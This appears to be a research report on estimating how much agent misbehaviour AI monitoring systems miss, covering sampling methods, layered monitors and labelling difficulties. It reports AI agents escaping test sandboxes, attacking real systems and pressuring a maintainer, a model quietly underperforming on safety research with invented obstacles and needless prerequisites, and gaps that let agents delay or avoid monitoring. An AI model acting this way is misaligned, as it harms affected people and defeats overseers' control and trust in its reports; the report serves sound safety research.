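The 3,000 reviews do put an upper bound on the base rate. Between 34 and about 1,030 of the million sessions are bad, so misbehaviour of the kind the company's reviewers recognise occurs in at most about one session in 1,000. But the company can't tell from this whether the ensemble catches most of that misbehaviour.

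### Reading where misbehaviour is more likely

Reviewers can reduce their workload by dividing the unflagged sessions into groups, called strata, and reading a larger share of the riskier strata. They then scale up the count from each stratum separately. If they read a tenth of one stratum and find four bad sessions, they estimate that it contains 40.

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with TrajBench, shows how much prioritising risky sessions can reduce the amount of review. It contains 31,264 sessions in which an agent called OpenClaw, running on six different models, worked through tasks from a public benchmark. Each session has a risk level based on signals such as failed tool calls, changes to stored data and unresolved uncertainty. Of the 31,135 sessions that completed the task, only 6% were high-risk, but these included 1,765 of the 2,904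 sessions labelled anomalous (61%).

Someone reading only the high-risk sessions would find anomalies about ten times as fast as someone reading at random. Estimating the overall anomaly rate to within one percentage point would take about 3,250 sessions with simple random sampling, or about 1,500 with the best split between high-risk sessions and the rest. The real saving may be smaller, because the model that assigned the labels had access to the same risk signals.

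The number of reviews needed falls most when a stratum cannot contain the misbehaviour at all. In the example of a million sessions, suppose that the 34 confirmed cases are all data leaks, and that in 900,000 of the unflagged sessions the agent could not send anything outside the company. Only the other 99,000 unflagged sessions could contain a missed leak, so about 8,700 clean reviews, a tenth of the earlier number, would be enough to show a recall of 50%. This holds only if the permission records are right.

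Without such an exclusion, stratified sampling is much better at showing that recall is poor than at showing that it is good. Suppose the reviewers select the 9,000 unflagged sessions with the highest suspicion scores, read 1,000 of them and find ten bad ones. That implies about 90 missed sessions in this stratum, and at least 43 at the lower end of the 95% interval. Recall is therefore no higher than about 44%, whatever the other 990,000 sessions contain. A simple random sample of 3,000 would probably have included none of those 90 sessions. But if the 1,000 high-scoring sessions had all been clean, the company would still know little about the other 990,000.

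Suspicion scores are also a poor guide to misbehaviour that the detectors can't see, so some strata should be based on other information. OpenAI has used reasoning models to look for signs in users' reactions that a model did something wrong, including signs the users themselves had not noticed. This could work well for a chat assistant, but an agent that runs unattended overnight has no user to react. OpenAI also has a sampling method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluations. With any such method, reviewers should also read a random sample of the remaining sessions, because otherwise they can't estimate the overall rate of misbehaviour.

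### OpenAI's random 5%

Employee reports are an easier source of unflagged cases. OpenAI found in March 2026 that its monitor had flagged every transcript its employees reported. This is evidence about recall because the employees found those cases without the monitor. If there had been 20 independent reports, for example, the monitor's recall on such cases would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. However, employees may report only the obvious cases, an objection raised in the GovAI study.

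OpenAI described a more systematic check on October 29. According to NDTV Profit, its monitoring system has four layers:

- Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- An investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence.
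- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before the system alerts a person.

The system also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. Training runs for the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

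Suppose the probes flag 90 sessions that the later layers confirm, and the random 5% sample yields two more confirmed cases. Two cases in 5% of the traffic imply about 40 in all of it, so the probes' recall is about 90 / 130, or 69%. Because the sample contains only two cases, the 95% interval is wide, from 38% to 95%. More traffic would narrow it. The check needs little human labour because the later layers review the sessions.

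If the probes and the AI reviewer both miss a kind of misbehaviour, it will not appear among the confirmed cases, and the estimate will be too high. People would have to read part of the 5% themselves to measure the recall of the whole system. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post contained no detection rates.

A random sample must also come from all the traffic, including sessions that never reached the monitors. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system with Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI has since fixed most of the faults. A sample from the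 monitor's own records would have missed the unreviewed sessions, so reviewers should sample from an independent list, such as server or billing records.

Because of false alarms, only some of the monitoring leads to a prompt human response. According to Diario TI, only alerts from training runs for the most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off this kind of alert for internal Codex traffic.

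### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an environment that was meant to be isolated. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained credentials there. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active during that test.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools. It estimated that this would add 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour through the strengthened system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging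 Face.

The replay shows that the system would now catch this incident, and roughly how soon. OpenAI can also repeat the replay after every change to the system, as testers do with planted cases.

But the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch other incidents, because OpenAI had changed the system in response to this one. Canale and Soulis stopped counting test cases as held out once they had used them to repair their detector, and the same standard applies here. Even if the case had been new to the system, detecting one incident out of one would only show that recall was above 2.5%.

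Two further replays would make the result more informative. The first would run the same records through the monitors OpenAI had before the incident. Their builders knew nothing of the incident, so this would be close to a blind test. If those monitors also raised an alert, the main failure in July was that nobody had switched them on. The second replay would use ordinary cybersecurity tests in which the agents stayed within bounds. Agents attack computers in those tests too, so a monitor that raised an alert on nearly all of them would also have caught the Hugging Face agents. The false positive rate on these runs would show whether the alert meant much.

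A replay also can't show what people would have done with the warning, or how the agents would have reacted to an intervention. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents, which seems plausible with 30 hours to spare.

The live detection in September is better evidence, because nobody could have used a recording of the escape to prepare the monitors. The model reached the internet through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, and a person began reviewing the escape 18 minutes after it happened. But the case is on record because the monitors caught it, and nobody can calculate recall from a list of successful detections, since it contains no misses.

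### Reviewing every run

When there are few enough sessions, reviewers can check them all and avoid sampling error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after a cybersecurity test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated computer networks, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. Automated scanning and manual analysis by experts found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

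AISI's general network monitoring had triggered an alert when data left a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. The alert led staff to one run, and the full review brought the total to ten. If AISI had read only the first run, it would have greatly underestimated the problem.

The rate was 8.2% (10 of 122 runs), but it applies only to these runs. They all used the same challenge, and they were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that another agent had left online. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, mostly in one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

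AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Reading those by hand would take more than 13,000 hours at 20 minutes each, so software has to do most of the searching, and someone then has to measure its recall.

### Underperformance that people noticed and monitors missed

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers began to notice that GPT-6 Astra was doing safety and alignment research poorly. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi, the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. The monitors did not flag this as misalignment. In most sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

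In the March comparison, the monitor had caught every case that employees reported, but it missed this whole class of cases, which people noticed because their work suffered. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models stalled for days and then moved quickly after a switch to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings.

OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

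| Sessions included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to conceal reduced help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

This is a strong argument for watching real use, since nobody had planted the behaviour, but a weaker one for reviewing sessions one at a time. A reviewer of one of these sessions would often see an agent that had run into difficulties and finished little of the task, which also happens to agents trying their best. The difference between 10% and 16% shows up only across many matched tasks.

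In employees' everyday use, Astra's written reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. Someone who read the reasoning for 1,000 random safety and alignment requests would find two or three such decisions on average, and would have about an 8% chance of finding none. OpenAI says 0.25% may be a lower bound, because most of the gap in its experiment remained after it removed the sessions with stated decisions.

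OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It is developing new monitors for the behaviour, but recall measured on one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that monitoring depends on how much a model's reasoning and actions reveal, and a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that does not. Reviewers would therefore need new samples after a major model change.

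### When the reviewers are wrong

The calculations so far assume that reviewers judge every session correctly. If they wrongly marked even one benign session in 1,000 as bad, they would report about three bad sessions in the sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions. That would scale up to about 1,000 misses across all unflagged sessions, and the ensemble's recall would appear to be 3% even if it had missed nothing. A second person should therefore check every session in the unflagged sample that reviewers mark as bad.

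OpenClawBench includes data for comparing a model's judgements as a reviewer with those of people. Its main labels are silver labels, which a model assigns and people check only on a sample. Two annotators independently labelled 300 of the sessions without seeing the silver labels, and Liu and colleagues settled the disagreements by applying written rules or reviewing the case again. The silver labels matched the final human labels on 280 sessions (93.3%). In all 20 mismatches, the model had labelled the session anomalous and the people had labelled it normal. The final human labels therefore agreed with only 25 of the model's 45 anomalous labels.

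A detector trained on silver labels can learn their mistakes. Liu and colleagues' detector had a precision of 66% against the silver labels on the full test set, but 45% against the human labels on the 300 sessions. Its recall was similar, at 81% and 84%. Someone with only the silver labels would have expected about a third of its flags to be false alarms, but by the human labels more than half were.

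The two human reviewers weren't consistent either. They agreed on whether there was an anomaly in 278 of the 300 sessions, or 92.7%, but they would have agreed on about 81% by chance because most sessions were normal. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they reached, is (0.927 − 0.807) / (1 − 0.807), or 0.62. They disagreed on 22 sessions, nearly as many as the 25 labelled anomalous in the end.

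Clearer instructions help model reviewers considerably. When Liu and colleagues gave the model MiniMax-M3 the full guide to the categories, its precision against the human labels rose from 19% to 54% and its recall from 72% to 100%. Many of its earlier mistakes probably came from instructions that didn't fully explain what the annotators counted in each category.

The silver labeller flagged too many normal sessions but caught all 25 anomalies, so a similar model could screen sessions before people read them. In the example of a million sessions, it could read the 88,000 unflagged sessions and pass on those it found suspicious. If it wrongly flagged 7.3% of normal sessions, as the silver labeller did, people would have to read about 6,400 sessions instead of 88,000. However, the model could miss some anomalies. Catching all 25 is compatible with a true recall of 86%, and the model could miss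 the same anomalies as any language model in the ensemble.

Reviewers also miss misbehaviour. If they miss half of the bad sessions in both the flagged and unflagged groups, the recall estimate doesn't change, because both counts are halved. But they will probably do worse on unflagged sessions, where no alert points them to a suspicious step. If they recognise 90% of the bad flagged sessions but only 50% of the bad unflagged ones, showing a recall of 50% takes about 158,000 clean reviews instead of 88,000.

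A builder could test reviewers, human or model, on sessions that others have already examined carefully. METR (2025) built the MALT dataset for a similar purpose, after it had begun using language models to monitor its evaluations and had no ground truth to check them against. MALT contains agent transcripts with behaviour that undermines an evaluation, mainly reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Some of this behaviour arose naturally, and some came from prompting the agents to misbehave. The dataset also includes many confirmed benign runs, so a builder can measure false accusations as well as misses.

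AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that MALT's natural cases come from METR's own test tasks instead of ordinary work, and that they include few examples of severe sandbagging. It also reports that 8,229 of the runs are unreviewed. If 1% of those (about 82) contained misbehaviour, and a builder treated all the unreviewed runs as benign, a detector that caught every bad run would appear to have raised about 82 false alarms.

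## The view that misbehaviour cannot yet be labelled reliably

More time and clearer instructions might help reviewers who misjudge sessions, but sceptics doubt that they would be enough for misbehaviour that depends on intent. Whether an agent deceived its user or deliberately underperformed depends on what it believed and what it was trying to do, and a trajectory often doesn't establish either. In those cases, reviewers could read many more sessions and still not know how to label them.

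In a July 2025 report, AISI raised a similar complaint about "scheming evaluations", which test whether models secretly misbehave. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI found that many of them relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. AISI compared them to 1970s research in which scientists read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make the most detailed case for this view in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector of strategic deception requires sessions that are clearly deceptive and sessions that are clearly honest, and they argue that researchers don't yet have these examples. Much of their discussion is about detectors that read a model's internal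 activity, but a detector that reads trajectories needs the same labels.

### Three reasons to doubt a label

An animal or a model can mislead others without planning to. A stick insect fools predators, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably just responding to the name. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe.

It is hard to tell which of these a given model resembles. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It may have planned to conceal information from the monitor, or acquired a habit of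 writing critically about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say further investigation is needed to settle the question. The basic method for such an investigation is to change the model's situation, especially what it has reason to believe, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that says something false may be writing fiction. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the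 prompt. However, the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction, and a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar isn't lying.

Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they were likely to see the MASK prompts in real use. All but one rated most of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real developers. This is only suggestive, since a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic unless asked.

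A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said it was Qwen. Telling the model to stop role-playing didn't make it give its real name. The same instruction almost always worked on the MASK characters, and it also worked when the prompt said "pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, the answer was honest, but a tester who knows that Gemini normally gives its real name might label it a lie.

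Labels can be wrong even when the relevant facts are in the prompt. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asked whether a church's staff knew about any rodents. The model admitted that they did, then invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK labelled the reply honest because it checks only one statement, in this case whether the staff knew. A language model that read the whole exchange labelled it deceptive. The two methods often disagreed, and when Smith and colleagues read the transcripts, they frequently agreed with the language model's label.

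All these cases reflect a general difficulty with inferring beliefs from behaviour. An observer who knows what an animal wants can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. A dog that wants food and waits by the cupboard probably believes there is food inside. With a language model, the observer is often unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Conversation adds little evidence, because the observer can only compare the model's statements with its other statements. An agent that uses tools provides more evidence, since its actions may contradict its statements.

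### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each of them useful but incomplete.

A tester could look for known falsehoods instead of deception. These are easier to produce because a model can state something it believes to be false without trying to mislead anyone. But the tester still has to establish what the model believed, which role-play and changed beliefs still make difficult. This approach would also miss the many kinds of agent misbehaviour that involve no false statement. The accounts agent could send the invoices to the wrong person without saying anything untrue, and the loan summaries could mislead through tone alone.

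Written reasoning is more direct evidence. If an agent writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But this method labels every session without such a statement as benign. Suppose an agent deceives people in 100 sessions and states its intention in 60 of them. A detector that catches only those 60 would have a measured recall of 100% but a true recall of 60%. OpenAI's experiment with Astra suggests that this gap can be large.

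Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a particular belief, for instance by training it on documents about a fictional world in which the belief is true. If the model then denies the belief, they can label the denial a lie only if they know the training worked. Slocum and colleagues found that this method sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the belief is implausible. Researchers can't check by asking the model if they have also trained it to hide the belief. A belief that affects other behaviour is easier to verify. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may choose its words accordingly even if it won't state the belief.

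Cases from real use avoid artificial prompts, and the agents' actions provide evidence about their beliefs. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases, particularly reward hacking in complex tasks. They also warn that real cases have more possible explanations than laboratory ones, and that current models may not deceive strategically in ordinary settings at all. If they don't, reviewing real sessions would produce plenty of useful examples of harmful behaviour but none of the strategic deception the detector was built to find.

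The remaining option is to train and test the detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. This might well work, as it often has in machine learning. The objection is that nobody could show that it had worked without some confidently labelled examples of strategic deception. A company would want evidence that the detector generalises before pausing a deployment because of an alert.

Smith and colleagues suggest a test that avoids labelling individual sessions. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one of them has the lie detector. If that model wins 120 of 200 games, the detector is probably useful, even if nobody knows which statements were lies. However, in a game such as werewolf, where players with a secret role have more reason to lie, the detector might learn to recognise the role instead of the lie. Current models may also be poor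 liars without a private place to reason. For an ensemble, the test would show whether it helps in that game, but would not measure its recall in accounts work.

### When two identical trajectories need different labels

A team of safety researchers ran into the same problem in 2025 when they built a "misalignment classifier", a language model that flags transcripts in which an agent knowingly breaks its developer's rules. They point out that intent depends on the agent that produced a trajectory as well as on the trajectory itself. For example, one agent may fail a test of dangerous skills because it lacks them, while another may fail on purpose. Their trajectories could be identical, and a detector given only the trajectories would have to score them the same.

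In one of the team's examples, an agent writes code that leaves a database open to attack. The session is a clear case of intentional misbehaviour if the agent, in its written reasoning, welcomes the flaw as an opportunity to escape. If the agent doesn't mention the flaw there, the same code may be an ordinary programming mistake.

This makes it particularly hard to measure what the classifier misses. It will tend to miss sessions with little evidence of intent, and people can't confidently label those either. A tester who searches for the classifier's worst failures will therefore find many sessions that may not be failures. The problem is smaller for a monitor meant to prevent a specific outcome, such as an agent copying confidential files. The tester can check whether the agent copied the files, and any copy the monitor didn't flag is a miss.

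The team still thinks that misalignment classifiers are worth using, because some cases are clear. Agents have tampered with the program that scores their work, for example, and could say afterwards that this was against the rules. The team describes its way of testing a classifier as the "least-bad" it could find. It has three parts:

- Set the threshold so that the classifier flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions.
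- Estimate precision by reading the flagged sessions.
- Estimate recall on a varied mix of known examples, including natural reward hacks from METR's MALT dataset, sessions from environments designed to provoke misbehaviour, and constructed cases.

The ordinary sessions were a substitute for real traffic. The team combined about 2,000 chatbot conversations with 471 honest agent runs and 526 runs from MALT, 26 of which contained misbehaviour. With a classifier based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 0.1% flag rate meant three flags in about 3,000 sessions, which is too few to set the threshold precisely. On new sessions of the same kind, the flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%.

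Recall at this threshold ranged from 0% to 85%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. It was much higher when agents reasoned openly about gaining power or resources, and low for several kinds of code sabotage. Recall was 7% on the natural reward hacks from MALT. Setting the threshold on sessions that included misbehaviour may partly explain this low figure, because three flags can cover at most three of the 26 bad runs in those sessions, or 12%.

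The team's reading of the flagged sessions shows how much the label matters:

| Flag rate | Sessions flagged | Misbehaviour | Ambiguous | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| About 1% | 25 | 6 | 14 | 5 |

At the higher flag rate, precision was 24% if all the ambiguous sessions were benign and 80% if all were misbehaviour. Reading more sessions would reduce the sampling error in both figures, but the gap would remain until somebody decided how to label the ambiguous ones. In many of these, users tried to get around a chatbot's restrictions or agents made up answers. All six confirmed cases came from MALT, so the test found no clear misbehaviour in the chatbot conversations or the honest runs.

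These early results come from a classifier the team had barely tuned, and a better one would probably have higher recall. Its recall figures would still mainly measure performance on clear cases, because those are the cases the team could get labels for.

### Labelling actions instead of intentions

A builder can avoid much of this difficulty by labelling what the agent did. For example, accessing a system without permission can count as misbehaviour whatever the agent believed. Smith and colleagues suggest that purely behavioural targets might be more productive than deception, although a detector for them would not strictly be a deception detector.

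AISI used labels of this kind to count unsanctioned actions in its July 2026 cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes these as actions beyond the intended scope of the evaluation and reports them in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. The count did not depend on when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI published the count before it knew this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

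*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models rewarded for misbehaving during training, includes a scenario in which an AI can enter an override code that stops an emergency call and leaves a person to die. The grading prompt defines entering the code as harmful only if the AI understood what it would do. If the AI thought the code would confirm the call, the label is "not harmful", although the action and the death are the same. The grader has to answer yes or no, so even a transcript that doesn't show what the AI understood gets a definite label.

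### One trajectory under both definitions

A real incident shows how the two kinds of label can differ. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described these actions as part of a simulation.

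| What the label requires | Label for this trajectory |
|---|---|
| The agent gained unauthorised access to an outside system | Misbehaviour |
| It also knew that the system was real | Unsettled |
| It also disregarded strong signs that the system was real | Misbehaviour, by Anthropic's later assessment |

In July, Anthropic reported that the model appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, the company said it should not have made such a strong claim about the model's beliefs based only on its written reasoning. It now attributes the same recorded actions to biased reasoning and recklessness.

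The new assessment relied heavily on experiments. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. With added evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, much as before. But when the model was told explicitly in a tool result that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route.

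These results make an innocent mistake less plausible, but they don't show that the model knew the truth. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading. AISI (2026), investigating its own incident, also found that the model's statements were a poor guide to its actions. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model agreed that attacking the target would be harmful and then attacked anyway.

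Both investigations support the argument that intent depends on the agent as well as the trajectory. The investigators had to rerun the model under changed conditions, which an ensemble that works from stored records can't do. A company could do this for a few serious incidents if it still had access to the same model, but it could hardly do it for thousands of sessions in a test set.

The choice of label also determines whether a detector made a mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read written reasoning and found that they would not have flagged this incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. That result is a false negative if the label is based on the action, but it is correct if misbehaviour requires knowledge and the July account was right.

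### What action-based labels leave out

Action-based labels are easier to check, and a tester can use them to confirm the hardest misses. They also cover mistakes a company would want to know about, since leaked invoices do the same damage whether or not the agent meant to leak them. But recall based on these labels does not measure how well an ensemble detects deliberate misbehaviour.

Suppose a company's agents gain unauthorised access in 40 sessions, 30 times by mistake and 10 times knowingly. In another 15 sessions, an agent deliberately does poor work using only permitted actions. The ensemble flags 27 of the mistakes, 9 of the knowing violations and none of the deliberately poor work. Its recall is 90% (36 of 40) for unauthorised access but 36% (9 of 25) for deliberate misbehaviour. The company could calculate the first figure from access records, but to calculate the second it would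 need to know what the agents had intended.

Some of the excluded behaviour can also be defined behaviourally, such as the gap in OpenAI's matched tests of Astra. But that label applies to a group of sessions, so it doesn't identify which individual sessions the ensemble should have flagged.

Action-based labels also need clear rules. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. Anthropic reasonably classes this as unauthorised access, but the model had no written list of permitted targets to check. The accounts agent's invoice session has a similar gap, but a reviewer can resolve it by asking the employee.

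## Do results on planted misbehaviour carry over to real misbehaviour?

Even when everyone agrees that an agent misbehaved, a detector that catches planted misbehaviour may miss real misbehaviour. Opinions differ on how likely this is.

Suppose ensemble A catches 90% of planted cases and ensemble B catches 70%. A builder might conclude that A will also catch more real misbehaviour than B. A stronger conclusion is that A will catch about 90% of real misbehaviour. The strongest is that A will catch even the kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

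Several studies have built detectors on one source of data and tested them on another. Their results give some support for ranking A above B, much less for the 90% figure, and almost none for the idea that A covers unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. The evidence is indirect because none of these studies had a large set of real, deliberate misbehaviour to test on. They tested on more realistic planted cases or on ordinary errors.

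### Ranking detectors

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that rankings carry over. In this paper, an agent is scheming if it deceives people about its actions and intentions while pursuing a goal they would not want. Each monitor is a language model with a prompt. It reads the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, but not the agent's written reasoning, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

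The team chose its monitors using 2,000 synthetic trajectories, half of which contained scheming. For the first thousand, a model wrote each trajectory in one go, and a second model's realism ratings guided the revisions. For the other thousand, one model played the agent while another simulated its tools.

The test used 7,500 trajectories in which agents ran real code in isolated environments. In half of them, the agent had a secret side task, such as forwarding sensitive emails to an outsider, and a program checked that the agent had completed it. The team deleted the secret instruction before giving the trajectory to a monitor.

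Storf and colleagues scored the monitors by their average recall across false positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor would score 1 and a random one 0.1. They tried 15 prompts with each of three models. The prompt and model that did best on the first synthetic set scored 0.866 on the test, and the pair that did best on the second scored 0.853.

With the model held fixed, the prompts that ranked worst, median and best on the first synthetic set ranked in the same order on the test. Of the prompts ranked on the second set, the median again beat the worst on the test, but the best did no better than the median. The synthetic cases could therefore help rule out poor prompts, but they were less reliable for choosing among good ones.

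Further tuning of the best prompts rarely helped. The team edited them by hand to correct particular errors and also ran automated optimisers, but only hand-editing on the first synthetic set significantly improved test performance. The other attempts left performance unchanged or made it worse, apparently because the prompts had become overfitted to quirks of the synthetic data. A smaller experiment with an open model, Kimi K2.6, gave a similar result. Choosing the best of the 15 prompts raised its score by 0.19, but neither further prompt tuning nor fine-tuning produced a significant additional gain.

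A monitor tuned on the realistic environments did no better than one tuned on synthetic sessions. The team tuned it on 1,000 separate trajectories from those environments, and it scored only 0.81. The tuning was brief and covered only some of the environments, so this doesn't show that synthetic data are better. But it does suggest that something besides the gap between synthetic and realistic data limits the monitors.

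These scores warrant caution because the realistic cases were also planted: the agents misbehaved on instruction. Successful monitors sometimes relied on code comments that gave the side task away, such as a mention that a change should be "subtle". An agent told to hide something may write such comments more often than one that misbehaves of its own accord.

The team also excluded about 49% of the runs with a side task because the agent had not completed it. The scores therefore don't cover failed attempts, which a company would also want to know about. The score also barely reflects performance at false positive rates up to 0.1%, roughly what an ensemble needs when one session in 1,000 is bad. Those rates make up only 1/200 of the range that the score covers, so a monitor that caught nothing at them would lose at most 0.005.

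The results in *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) are more mixed. Trajectory Guard is a small detector trained on 5,752 good trajectories. It checks whether an agent's steps suit the task, and it also tries to reconstruct the sequence of steps, which it should do badly if the sequence is malformed. Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other good trajectories. When the task was a customer's request about roaming charges and a phone upgrade, for instance, GPT-5 added a search for new apps to download.

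Advani then tested the detector and four language models on two outside collections, the security benchmark RAS-Eval and Who&When, which contains logs of failures by multi-agent systems. The table shows each detector's recall.

| Detector | GPT-5's insertions (836 cases) | RAS-Eval (3,802) | Who&When (184) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 98% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 97% | 96% | 79% |
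| DeepSeek v3.2 | 94% | 90% | 100% |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 86% | 92% |
| Phi-3-mini | 82% | 76% | 88% |

The ranking on RAS-Eval is the same as on the planted cases, except that the top two swap. On Who&When, GPT-4o Mini drops from second to last. Its recall falls from 97% to 79%, which is too large a drop to be explained by chance, even with only 184 logs. A builder who had picked GPT-4o Mini for its recall on planted cases would have chosen well for RAS-Eval but badly for Who&When.

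Such reversals are common in anomaly detection. The largest study of the problem, *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015), ran eight algorithms on each of 25,685 benchmarks, nearly all made from 19 real datasets. The study varied how rare the anomalies were, how much they resembled normal records, how tightly they clustered, and how many irrelevant features the data contained.

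A statistical model with all these factors explained 50% of the variation in AUC (on a transformed scale). It explained 45% without the choice of algorithm and 26% without the source dataset, so the choice of test data affected the score far more than the choice of detector. The next table gives the study's averages for three of the algorithms, converted back to AUC.

| Benchmarks included | Isolation forest | Angle-based method | Density-based method |
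|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| No irrelevant features | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Many irrelevant features | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Tightly clustered anomalies | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Four datasets picked to change the winner | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The row for clustered anomalies is particularly relevant to planting because cases from a single pipeline tend to resemble one another, as the attacks in AgentDrift do. If real misbehaviour is more varied, a planted test may favour the wrong detector. Emmott and colleagues also found that benchmarks from real data were generally harder than those from a synthetic dataset they made for comparison, and they recommend using as many sources as is reasonable. Their data were tables of numbers rather than agent sessions, but there is no obvious reason for agent sessions to be easier.

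Planted cases are good enough to rule out clearly poor detectors. But when two detectors score within a few points of each other, a different set of cases could easily reverse their ranking.

### Whether the recall figure carries over

Trajectory Guard's recall was 91% on GPT-5's insertions, 86% on RAS-Eval and 92% on Who&When. Recall seems to carry over almost unchanged, and Advani presents this as evidence that the detector generalises to real failures.

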